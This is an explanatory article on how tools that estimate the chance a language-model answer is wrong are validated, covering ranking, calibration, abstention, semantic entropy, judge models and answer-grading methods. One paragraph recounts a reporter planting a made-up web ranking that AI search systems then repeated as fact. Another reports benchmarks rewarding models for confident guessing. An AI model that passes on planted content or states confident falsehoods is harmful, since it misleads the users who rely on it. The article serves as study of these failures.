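# Validation of tools that estimate the probability that a language model answer is wrong

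## What an error-risk estimate claims

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token by its probability given the text so far. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that the model does not compute the probability that the whole answer is correct while writing it. Error-risk estimators are tools that try to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Some give each answer a score, which need only be higher where an error is more likely. Others give a probability of error, or a limit that the error rate should not exceed. A system can use these numbers to decide which answers to send straight to the user and which to send to a person for checking.

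*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Suppose an estimator had displayed "risk of error: 5%" beside the first answer. That answer was wrong, but the estimate may still have been right, because about one in twenty answers given a 5% risk should be wrong.

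That depends on which of three claims the number stands for.

1. An answer marked 5% is less likely to be wrong than an answer marked 20%. This is a claim about ranking, or discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher risk score than a random right one (0.5 is guessing).
2. Of all the answers marked 5%, about 5% are wrong. This is calibration, and a common measure of it is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed error rates.
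3. Of the answers that the system gives out, at most 5% are wrong. This is a limit on an error rate. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that choose a cut-off with the help of labelled examples, can guarantee such limits under certain assumptions.

A tool can rank answers by risk, match the observed error frequency, or keep the error rate of released answers below a limit, and it can do any one of these while failing at the other two. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a tool assigns a 1% risk of error to every right answer and 4% to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the percentages are far too low for the wrong answers, and a system that releases everything rated below 5% will release all 20 errors. If the tool instead assigns 20% to every answer, it matches the observed frequency exactly but can't rank the answers, and the only way to stay within a 5% limit is to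 release nothing. Finally, suppose a better model errs on 3 questions in 100, and a tool assigns its answers random numbers between 30% and 60%. The error rate stays below 5% only because the model makes few errors, since the numbers neither rank the answers nor match the error frequency.

Real estimators can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Alves and Vermeersch graded 10,705 answers from a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, nearly all of them to questions about a given passage. They compared a trained classifier that reads the model's internal state with the confidence the model writes down when asked. The classifier ranked well but was poorly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.22. The written confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, not far from guessing, and an ECE of 0.07. It was better calibrated, despite being nearly useless for telling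 right answers from wrong ones, because the model was right about 81% of the time and the written confidences, which took only eight distinct values, clustered near that rate.

Poor ranking is a more serious fault than poor calibration because recalibration cannot fix it. Recalibration uses labelled answers to fit a map from scores to probabilities. It reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.006 but did not change its ranking, because this kind of map preserves the order of the answers.

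A good AUROC can also be misleading. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated estimator that ignores the answer's text and uses only the question's difficulty. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with perfect ECE. Such an estimator would assign the same risk to all three of DeepSeek's dates and to the correct date.

### One answer cannot test a probability

Kalai's birthday either is 3 July or is not, so the 5% risk of error assigned to that answer can't be how often the answer is wrong. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting its errors would only measure how often the model gets that question wrong.

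One can test an error-risk estimate by collecting many answers that received the same estimate and checking how often they are wrong. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The test needs a large batch of answers. A batch of 20 will contain no errors 36% of the time if the true error rate is 5%, and 12% of the time if it is 10%, so an error-free batch of that size is weak evidence about the true rate. With 1,000 answers, a true rate of 5% should give about 36 to 64 errors, and a true rate of 10% would be easy to distinguish from it.

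Checking a low risk estimate takes an even larger sample. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested Jev, a model for making decisions rather than writing text, and found 728 answers in Portuguese with a displayed confidence of 1.00, which after rounding means at least 99.5%. Four of these answers were wrong, about as many as expected at 99.5% confidence. But the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 0.15% to 1.40%, a ninefold range.

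An error rate measured over many answers does not establish the probability that one particular answer is wrong, however large the sample. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random in advance and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Rainfall records look the same in both worlds, so no amount of outcome data can show what the probability of rain was on a given day. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves a related result: when no two cases are exactly alike, no test on a finite dataset can verify that an ordinary, non-random forecaster is calibrated for each individual case. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check, because failing it discredits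 the forecasts but bad forecasters can also pass it.

Error-risk estimates also face what philosophers call the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 observation that a single event belongs to many classes, and that different classes yield different probabilities. The birthday answer belongs to the class of all DeepSeek's answers, to its answers about birthdays, and to its answers about the birthdays of people whom the training text hardly mentions. These classes may have different error rates. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model just trained on that text to err on at least 20% of birthday facts. An estimate of 5% could therefore be right for all DeepSeek's answers but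 far too low for those about rarely mentioned people's birthdays.

Requiring calibration only within a chosen set of groups does not help keep the scores' meaning consistent. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who knew the right class for each individual could look up that class's rate and would not need calibration within groups for this purpose.

Individual estimates can still be challenged. If one tool gives 5% and another gives 40% across many answers, somebody can measure how often those answers are actually wrong. Roth and colleagues show that the result must count against at least one of the tools. It will not reveal the true risk of the birthday answer, if it has one.

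### Rates that hold only on average

Suppose a tool assigns a 5% risk of error to each of 1,000 answers, and 50 turn out to be wrong. The tool is perfectly calibrated overall on these answers. But if the errors include 18 of the 900 answers in English and 32 of the 100 in other languages, the risk is 2% for English speakers and 32% for everybody else.

Such gaps occur in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Gaps can remain even when answers are divided by topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined computer-security answers to which an estimator, already corrected topic by topic, gave a 70–80% chance of being right. Its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right.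 These figures were close only because overconfidence in some answers offset underconfidence in others. Where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

Limits on error rates have the same weakness, because the usual guarantee applies to the whole population and not to each group within it. For example, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used conformal prediction to produce sets of possible results that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The sets met that target overall, but the rate was about 94% for women, about 86% for men, and about 82% for people aged 60 and over, who had the highest cardiovascular risk.

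An average error rate applies to a particular mix of questions, and users may ask a different mix. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single cut-off meant to keep errors at or below 10%. After the mix of question groups changed, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

### What counts as wrong

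So far "wrong" has meant false. Many tools predict some other event, and the word "hallucination" obscures the difference. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods, but note that it also commonly means text not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

The company Vectara makes detectors that compare an answer with a supplied document. Its *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* defines an answer as hallucinated if the document does not support it, so a true answer can be a hallucination. In an example suggested in the model card for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the source text gives Berlin as the capital of France, and the answer "Paris" therefore counts as hallucinated.

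A source can also support a false answer, which is more worrying. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a web page ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. He made up the ranking and wrote the page in 20 minutes, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). Within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A tool that checks answers against that page should give their false answer a low risk, and that estimate would be correct by the tool's own definition of error.

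Other estimators ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. This works well on the birthday question, where three attempts gave three different dates. It works less well on another of Kalai and colleagues' questions, which asks how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number. Disagreement is a sign of error, but a model can also repeat a mistake quite consistently.

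A tool can also estimate the chance that the model would decline to answer. This estimate predicts the model's behaviour, which depends on how its developers trained it. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore one that admits ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 was explicitly allowed to withhold the birthday but gave three false ones. This evidence suggests that a low chance of declining is a poor reason to believe an answer.

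### Declining to answer

An estimator becomes useful when something happens to the risky answers. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, because the estimated risk is too high. The selective error rate is the share of wrong answers among those the system chose to give, and the answer rate is the share of questions it answered. (Some papers call the answer rate "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction.)

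Take again 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a score that ranks them decently but not perfectly. The system declines the riskiest ones first:

| Declined | Answered | Wrong among those answered | Selective error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 33 |

All of the improvement comes from the ranking. Declining 50 answers at random would leave about 10 errors among the other 50, so the error rate would still be about 20%.

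In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the system was right 81% of the time when it answered every question. When their classifier decided which answers to withhold, the system answered 62.1% of the questions and got 95% of those right. More than half of the withheld answers were correct. When the model's written confidence was used instead, no cut-off gave 95% accuracy, even though that confidence had a low expected calibration error (ECE).

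Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share of cases that a system must decline to bring its error rate under a limit, even with a perfect score. For a model with a 24% error rate and a limit of 10%, the share is 15.6%. Out of 100 cases, if every refusal removes an error, 8.4 errors remain among 84.4 answers. A system using any real score will have to decline more.

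A selective error rate means little without the answer rate. Salem and colleagues gave two small models the same 10% error limit on a set of science questions. Gemma-3-4B had the lower selective error rate, 5.4% against 7.0% for Qwen3-4B, but it answered only 29.4% of the questions, while Qwen answered 84.9%. When the models answered every question, Gemma was wrong 22.3% of the time and Qwen 12.6%.

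### From a score to a number someone can use

Validating the 5% beside the birthday requires checking five things. First, the score must carry information about errors, whatever the tool computes it from. Second, the labels, which are the right-or-wrong verdicts on the test answers, must concern the event that matters to the user. If they are too lenient, the tool will look well calibrated but let errors through. Third, the measurement must fit the claim and include enough answers both overall and in the important groups. A high AUROC, for example, doesn't show that answers given a 5% risk are wrong 5% of the time. Fourth, the threshold must be tested on answers that weren't used to choose it. One of Alves and Vermeersch's estimators, with a threshold chosen for 97% right, reached only 94.2% on new answers, almost twice the intended error rate. Fifth, the conditions of use must resemble those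 of the test. On six sets of questions from outside its training data, their best classifier could still reach 95% right with a newly chosen threshold, but the answer rate fell from 62.1% to 20.7%.

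## How estimators score an answer

The table lists the main sources of evidence that error-risk estimators use, and the extra work each source requires once the model has written its answer.

| Family | What it reads | Extra work per answer | Labelled answers needed for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None | No |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of "True" as a reply | One short call to the model | No |
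| Asking for a probability | A number that the model writes | A few tokens or one short call | No |
| Agreement, including semantic entropy | Further answers to the same question | Often 5 to 15 more answers, plus comparisons | No |
| Classifier on activations | Numbers inside the model | Very little after training | Yes |
| Judge model | The question and the answer | One call per judge | No |
| Source check | The answer and a document | A comparison, often after a search | No |

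The last column concerns only the score. Recalibrating it into a probability of error takes labelled answers in every family.

### Token probabilities

The evidence that takes the least extra computation to obtain is the set of probabilities the model computed while writing the answer. At each step, the model computed a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole text. This is the probability that the model would write these words, not the probability that they are true.

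The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer scores 0.90 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean (for an answer of T tokens, the T-th root of the product), which is 0.95 in both cases. But the mean can stay high even when the token that matters most has a low probability. Suppose a twenty-token sentence states a birthday, and the model assigned 0.99 to nineteen of the tokens and 0.20 to the day of the month. The geometric mean is still 0.91. Using the lowest token probability as the score would give 0.20, but that score also drops when the model had several good words to choose from. Alternative wordings can lower the probability of a whole answer too. A model that divides its probability evenly between "3 July" and "July 3" can't give either more than 0.5,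 even if it never produces another date.

*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tracks where in the answer the uncertainty occurs. For each token, it records the surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of the token's probability, and the entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible tokens. In the example, the surprisal is 1.61 for the day of the month and 0.01 for each of the other tokens. The method then computes a risk R as a weighted sum of three terms: a measure of entropy that weights tokens by position, the highest entropy in any short stretch of the answer, and the total surprisal, adjusted for length. Its confidence score is exp(−R). The method needs only the single pass that generates the answer. Among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharper local peaks were wrong more often.

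Although exp(−R) lies between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. A second version, TRACE+, fits a logistic regression to labelled answers and outputs a probability. On four question sets answered by the model Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE+ had an average AUROC of 0.79. The best of 19 existing scores, the log-probability of the whole answer, reached 0.76. All 21 methods did poorly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, with no AUROC above 0.67. One likely reason is that a model can write a widespread falsehood without any drop in token probability.

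Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial interfaces do not return them. For this reason, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, could not compute scores based on token probabilities for GPT-3.5.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The software shows the model a question and the model's answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the reply "True", so it requires access to token probabilities. A simpler method, which works through any interface, is to ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right.

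Neither written confidence nor P(True) is reliably better. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared them on answers by GPT-4o-mini. Written confidence ranked answers better on 1,000 trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.77, but P(True) did better on 1,000 school arithmetic problems, with 0.83 against 0.65.

A model generates a written "95%" token by token like any other text, and nothing in the procedure compares it with how often such answers are right. Small models can be very bad at estimating this probability. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state the probability that its answers to trivia and web-search questions were wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 42% and the AUROC was 0.52, about as good as guessing. Telling the model to reason about its uncertainty first improved these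 to 34% and 0.66. Both methods also rely on the model to notice its own mistake. If it learned a wrong birthday from its training text, it draws on that same text when it estimates whether its answer is wrong.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Agreement scores measure how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The answers differ because models normally pick tokens partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Agreement scores need only the text of the answers, so they work with any model.

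The simplest agreement score is the exact match rate, the share of repeats identical to the original answer. DeepSeek's first date for Kalai's birthday, 3 July, matched neither of the other two, so the rate is 0. Exact matching suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but treats "3 July" and "July 3" as a disagreement. The non-contradiction score avoids this with an entailment model, a smaller language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each repeat, the software computes the probability of contradiction in both directions, averages the two and subtracts the result from 1. The score is the mean of these values over all repeats. Other agreement scores turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are.

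More repeats improve the ranking, with diminishing returns. Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two each of arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and open-answer questions. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) each gave an original answer and 15 more at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers recomputed every agreement score using 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 of the extra answers. For GPT-4o on one multiple-choice set, the scores' AUROCs rose from 0.54–0.57 with one extra answer to 0.75–0.80 with fifteen. Each added answer helped less than the one before in most of the 24 combinations of model and question set.

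This is expected, because each added repeat reduces sampling error by less than the one before. Suppose a model repeats its original answer 70% of the time in the long run. With one repeat, the measured match rate can only be 0 or 1. The standard deviation of the sampling error is 0.46 with one repeat, 0.20 with five and 0.12 with fifteen. Going from one repeat to five therefore removes about three times as much error as going from five to fifteen.

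Extra answers are useless if they are all the same. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its original answer 99% of the time on one multiple-choice set and practically always on the other. The agreement scores for these answers had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.56, and adding repeats did not help. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) reports that, for short answers in general, sampling often returns near-identical texts because it favours high-probability tokens. The estimates also vary between runs because each run draws a different small set of answers.

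### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Two answers belong to the same group if an entailment model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy, in nats, is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is the share of answers in a group.

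Take ten answers to the question about Kalai's birthday. Suppose seven mean 3 July, two mean 15 June and one means 1 January:

- 3 July: −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25
- 15 June: −0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.32
- 1 January: −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.23

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten answers gave different dates, it would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten answers. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.65 here.

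If all ten answers are 3 July, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is zero and the confidence is 1.00. The correct date is in autumn, so all ten answers are wrong. The calculation doesn't use the correct date, so the entropy would also be zero if all ten answers were right.

Agreement therefore measures stability, which is how often the model gives the same answer to a question. Stability is often a sign of truth, because a model without a learned answer tends to produce a different guess each time. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) reports that consistent answers were commonly more likely to be correct across eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries. But a false belief widespread in the training text, or a flawed way of processing the question, can produce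 answers just as stable as those based on knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong letter counts, for example, form at most two groups ("2" and "3"), with an entropy of at most 0.69 nats and a confidence score of about 0.70 or higher. In the birthday example, the confidence would still be 0.65 if the seven agreeing answers were right.

Varied answers can also be correct. A model asked to name a city in France might give ten different cities and be right every time. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge and the randomness that remains when a question has several possible answers. Semantic entropy combines the two in one number.

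The entropy score also depends more on the question than on the answer shown. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.80 nats whether the user sees 3 July, from the largest group, or 1 January, from the smallest. The exact match rate depends on which answer the user sees. With the other nine answers as repeats, 3 July would match six of them and 1 January would match none.

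Grouping errors also change the result. If the entailment model split the seven matching answers into groups of four and three because of their wording, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 nats even though the dates were the same. A small sample can also miss meanings. A date that the model gives 10% of the time will be absent from 35% of ten-answer samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* confirms that the standard calculation underestimates the true entropy, which makes the model look more stable than it is. Taking more samples reduces this error, but the estimate still measures only the model's stability.

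### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and entropy does not convert naturally into a probability. Jenane and colleagues address both problems by training a model to state a calibrated risk of error directly. They first had Qwen2.5-7B answer each training question several times and computed an entropy from the similarities among the answers. They then used labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts entropy into a probability of error, a technique called Platt scaling. Finally, they showed the model a question with one of its answers, had it reason about its uncertainty and state a number, and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to move this number towards the fitted probability.

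The reward is 1 minus the gap between the probability the model states and the fitted probability, with any gap below 0.05 counted as 0.05. If the fitted probability is 0.40, the model receives a reward of 0.95 for stating 0.42 and 0.70 for stating 0.70. The answer is fixed during training, so the model cannot raise its reward by changing it. After training, the model writes one more passage per answer to give its estimate and needs no repeated sampling.

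On new trivia and web-search questions, the ECE fell from 42% to 7.2%, and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On arithmetic problems, which the training did not include, the ECE fell from 32% to 3.2%, but the AUROC reached only 0.67. The trained model's risk estimates for arithmetic were therefore about right overall, but they separated wrong answers from correct ones much less well than on the trivia and web-search questions.

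The researchers also trained a version whose reward depended directly on whether the answer was right. It ranked trivia and web-search answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 16%. On arithmetic its ECE was 33%, no better than before training. This comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, so it does not show which reward is better for larger models.

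The entropy-based version also shares the weakness of agreement scores. Every perfectly stable answer has an entropy of zero, so the fitted curve assigns them all the same target. If 12% of stable answers in the labelled data are wrong, the target will be about 12% whether the ten identical answers are right or wrong. That target describes the group reasonably well, and better than a confidence of 1.00 would, but it does not train the model to rate the wrong answers as riskier.

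### Classifiers, judges and source documents

An estimator needs other evidence to tell whether an answer the model gives consistently is correct. One source is the model's activations, the numbers each of its layers computes as it writes. Researchers collect the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's SAPLMA, from 2023, is an early example. In Yaldiz and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy, without generating extra answers.

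The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with models available only through a company's interface. It also learns whatever separated right from wrong answers in its training data, which may not carry over to other questions. Alves and Vermeersch's answer rate, for example, fell on new question sets. The classifier's output is a number between 0 and 1 fitted to labelled errors, which is closer to a probability than the other raw scores, but the output of Alves and Vermeersch's classifier still needed recalibration.

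A judge model is a language model that receives the question and the proposed answer and rates whether the answer is right. Bouchard and Chauhan instruct the judge to give a number from 0 to 100 and include two examples, a rating of 4 for "Benjamin Franklin" as the first president of the United States and a rating of 99 for "4" as the sum of 2 and 2. The software divides the rating by 100 to get a stated confidence, which may come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer.

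A judge model that cannot solve a problem has little basis for assessing an answer to it. GPT-3.5 was barely better than guessing when it judged answers to one set of arithmetic problems, whichever of the four models had written them. GPT-4o, which answered the most questions correctly, was the best judge in 19 of the 24 combinations. Using a different model as judge can expose mistakes that the answering model makes consistently, but if both learned the same misconception, the judge may approve it.

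The remaining family compares the answer with a document that the user supplies or the software finds by searching. An entailment model or a specially trained checker estimates whether the document supports the answer. This can catch a stable error if the document contains the right information. In *UQLM*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out that such checks can also approve answers that merely repeat the wording of the prompt, and that web searches add delay and may bring in false information. Outside evidence does not guarantee better scores either. In Yaldiz and colleagues' trivia tests, a check based on Google searches had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.78 for two models, both lower than with semantic entropy.

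Long answers are difficult for every family of estimators to score. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that most existing methods suit short answers and do not transfer well to long ones. The usual approach is to split the text into claims, score each one and combine the scores. Yaldiz and colleagues tested methods on 50 biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, which contained 1,290 claims, about 26 each. The methods ranked individual claims only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.72.

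The score for a long answer depends heavily on how the scores for its individual claims are combined. If a biography makes 26 claims, each with an independent 3% risk of being false, the average risk is 3%, but the chance of at least one error is 55%. Users can't interpret a single score for a long answer unless they know which of these it represents.

### What the released packages compute

Several free software packages implement these methods. They differ in how much access to the model they need and in whether anyone has fitted their "confidence" scores to observed errors.

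**UQLM**, from the American health-care company CVS Health, offers agreement scores, token-probability scores, judge models and weighted averages of these. Agreement scores and judges work with any chat model. The token-probability scores need an interface that returns those probabilities. UQLM's developers call these "white-box" methods, although they do not use activations. (Yaldiz and colleagues call them "grey-box" and keep "white-box" for methods that read the model's internals.)

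All UQLM scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more confidence. The developers rescaled formulas where necessary to fit this range, as with semantic entropy above. By default, none of the scores is a fitted probability. The ready-made average combines exact matches, non-contradiction and the model's own judgement of its answer. A user with labelled answers can tune the weights, usually to improve AUROC or the F1 score, which measures how well a cut-off separates right from wrong answers. Tuning for either measure does not make the scores match error frequencies.

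Other software still presents the scores as risks. Documentation from Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, includes code that subtracts the UQLM confidence from 1 and labels the result "risk". With semantic entropy as the score, the ten birthday answers would get a risk of 0.35, and DeepSeek's ten wrong letter counts would get 0.30 at most. The subtraction reverses the scale but adds no information about how often such answers are wrong.

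UQLM also has a setting that replaces the original answer with one from the most probable meaning group, so testers need to check which answer the user receives.

LM-Polygraph, first released in 2023, collects methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, such as token-probability and entropy scores. It builds on Hugging Face's software for running open models, which gives direct access to token probabilities and activations. Yaldiz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it did not include trained classifiers or checks against documents. These raw uncertainty scores are useful for ranking answers but are not probabilities of error.

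**TruthTorchLM**, Yaldiz and colleagues' own package, has the widest range, with over 30 methods. Some need only text, some need token probabilities, and some, including SAPLMA, need activations. The raw scores have different scales, and some are negative with no lower limit, so the package offers two operations that its developers call calibration. Isotonic regression uses labelled answers to fit a rising curve from scores to observed rates of correctness, so its output is a fitted probability. Min-max normalisation rescales the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, even if every answer in the batch is right.

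**PolygraphLLM** is a separate package, despite its similar name. Cisco's *PolygraphLLM* page presents it as a toolkit for detecting plausible but incorrect or fabricated statements. Some of its methods need only text, and others use the model's probabilities or internals. Its main addition is a variant of semantic entropy that measures how similar each pair of answers is, so partly similar answers don't have to be put in either the same group or different ones. This may reduce grouping errors, but ten identical wrong answers still get the same similarity scores as ten identical right ones. Cisco describes no step that fits these scores to labelled errors.

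### Calculators with hand-chosen weights

Some web calculators display a hallucination risk without examining an answer at all. Ben-Joseph, in *LLM Hallucination Risk Calculator*, asks the user for six settings: the temperature T, the clarity of the prompt C (out of 10), how well the training data cover the subject D (as a percentage), the quality of the model's alignment training A (out of 10), the context length L in tokens, and the model's size P in billions of parameters. The formula is:

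Risk = 100 × B × (0.5 + 0.5 × M)

B adds up five terms, each multiplied by its weight:

| Setting | Term | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | T/2 | 0.35 |
| Prompt clarity | (10 − C)/10 | 0.20 |
| Subject coverage | (100 − D)/100 | 0.15 |
| Alignment quality | (10 − A)/10 | 0.15 |
| Context length | L/16,000 | 0.15 |

M depends only on the model's size:

M = 1 − log₁₀(P + 1)/3

If a user enters 7 for clarity, 70% for coverage and 7 for alignment, for a model with 70 billion parameters, a temperature of 1 and a context of 4,000 tokens, then B is 0.36, M is 0.38 and the estimated risk is 25%, which the calculator classes as moderate. Lowering the temperature to 0 cuts the estimate to 13%, which the calculator classes as low, with responses "usually reliable". But at temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token, so if it has no record of Kalai's birthday, it will give the same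 unfounded date every time.

Ben-Joseph chose the weights, and the page doesn't mention using labelled answers to do so. Three of the six inputs are the user's impressions. Ben-Joseph calls the estimate provisional and recommends comparing it with observed behaviour. To turn the formula into a real estimator, somebody would have to measure error rates under many combinations of settings and fit the weights to the results.

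Even then, the calculator could not rank answers produced under the same settings. It would give them all the same risk, so the AUROC among them would be exactly 0.5. For example, an answer about Einstein's birthday and one about Kalai's would both get 25%. The calculator never receives the question, whereas the better-known one based on an "information budget" sends the question to a model.

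## How test answers are labelled right or wrong

Errors in the correctness labels make the test of an estimator less reliable. If a correct answer is labelled wrong, an estimator that rightly gave it a low risk of error scores worse on that answer than one that gave it a high risk. Because test sets often contain thousands of answers, researchers mostly use software instead of human graders. The software compares each answer with a reference answer written in advance.

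### Four ways to grade an answer

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for grading summaries, counts overlapping words. The common variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Its F1 score combines the share of the answer's words that belong to this sequence with the share of the reference's words that do. An answer counts as right if its score reaches a threshold chosen by the researcher. A judge model can also label answers. It is given the reference, unlike a judge used as an estimator. Human graders can do the same job but cost much more.

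All four methods can fail on a single question. *The Illusion of Progress*, discussed below, gives the example "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?", with "1813" as the reference. The ROUGE-L answer in this table comes from that paper, and the other three are invented:

| Method | Answer | Label | What is wrong with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "In 1813" | Wrong | The answer gives the reference date |
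| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | Wrong | Only one word in twelve matches, so the F1 score is 0.15 |
| Judge model | "Charlotte Brontë published it in 1813." | Right, if the judge checks only the date | The author is false |
| Human graders | "Jane Austen drafted it in 1796 and 1797." | Wrong, if they follow the reference | The reference gives the year of publication |

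Human graders can mislabel an answer by following their instructions if the reference answer is wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) told their graders to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

ROUGE-L's formula gives long answers low scores even when they are correct. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the F1 score is 2/(n + 1), so at a threshold of 0.3 a correct answer longer than five words fails. Short false answers can easily pass. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

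### ROUGE labels against judge labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the choice of labelling method matters. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google (the NQ-Open set), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without seeing the passages. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and counted refusals as wrong.

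They tested six estimators. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy measure the spread of ten sampled answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the model's activations vary. The table gives each one's average AUROC over the three question sets, along with that of a "detector" that merely counts the length of the answer:

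| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Answer length alone | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

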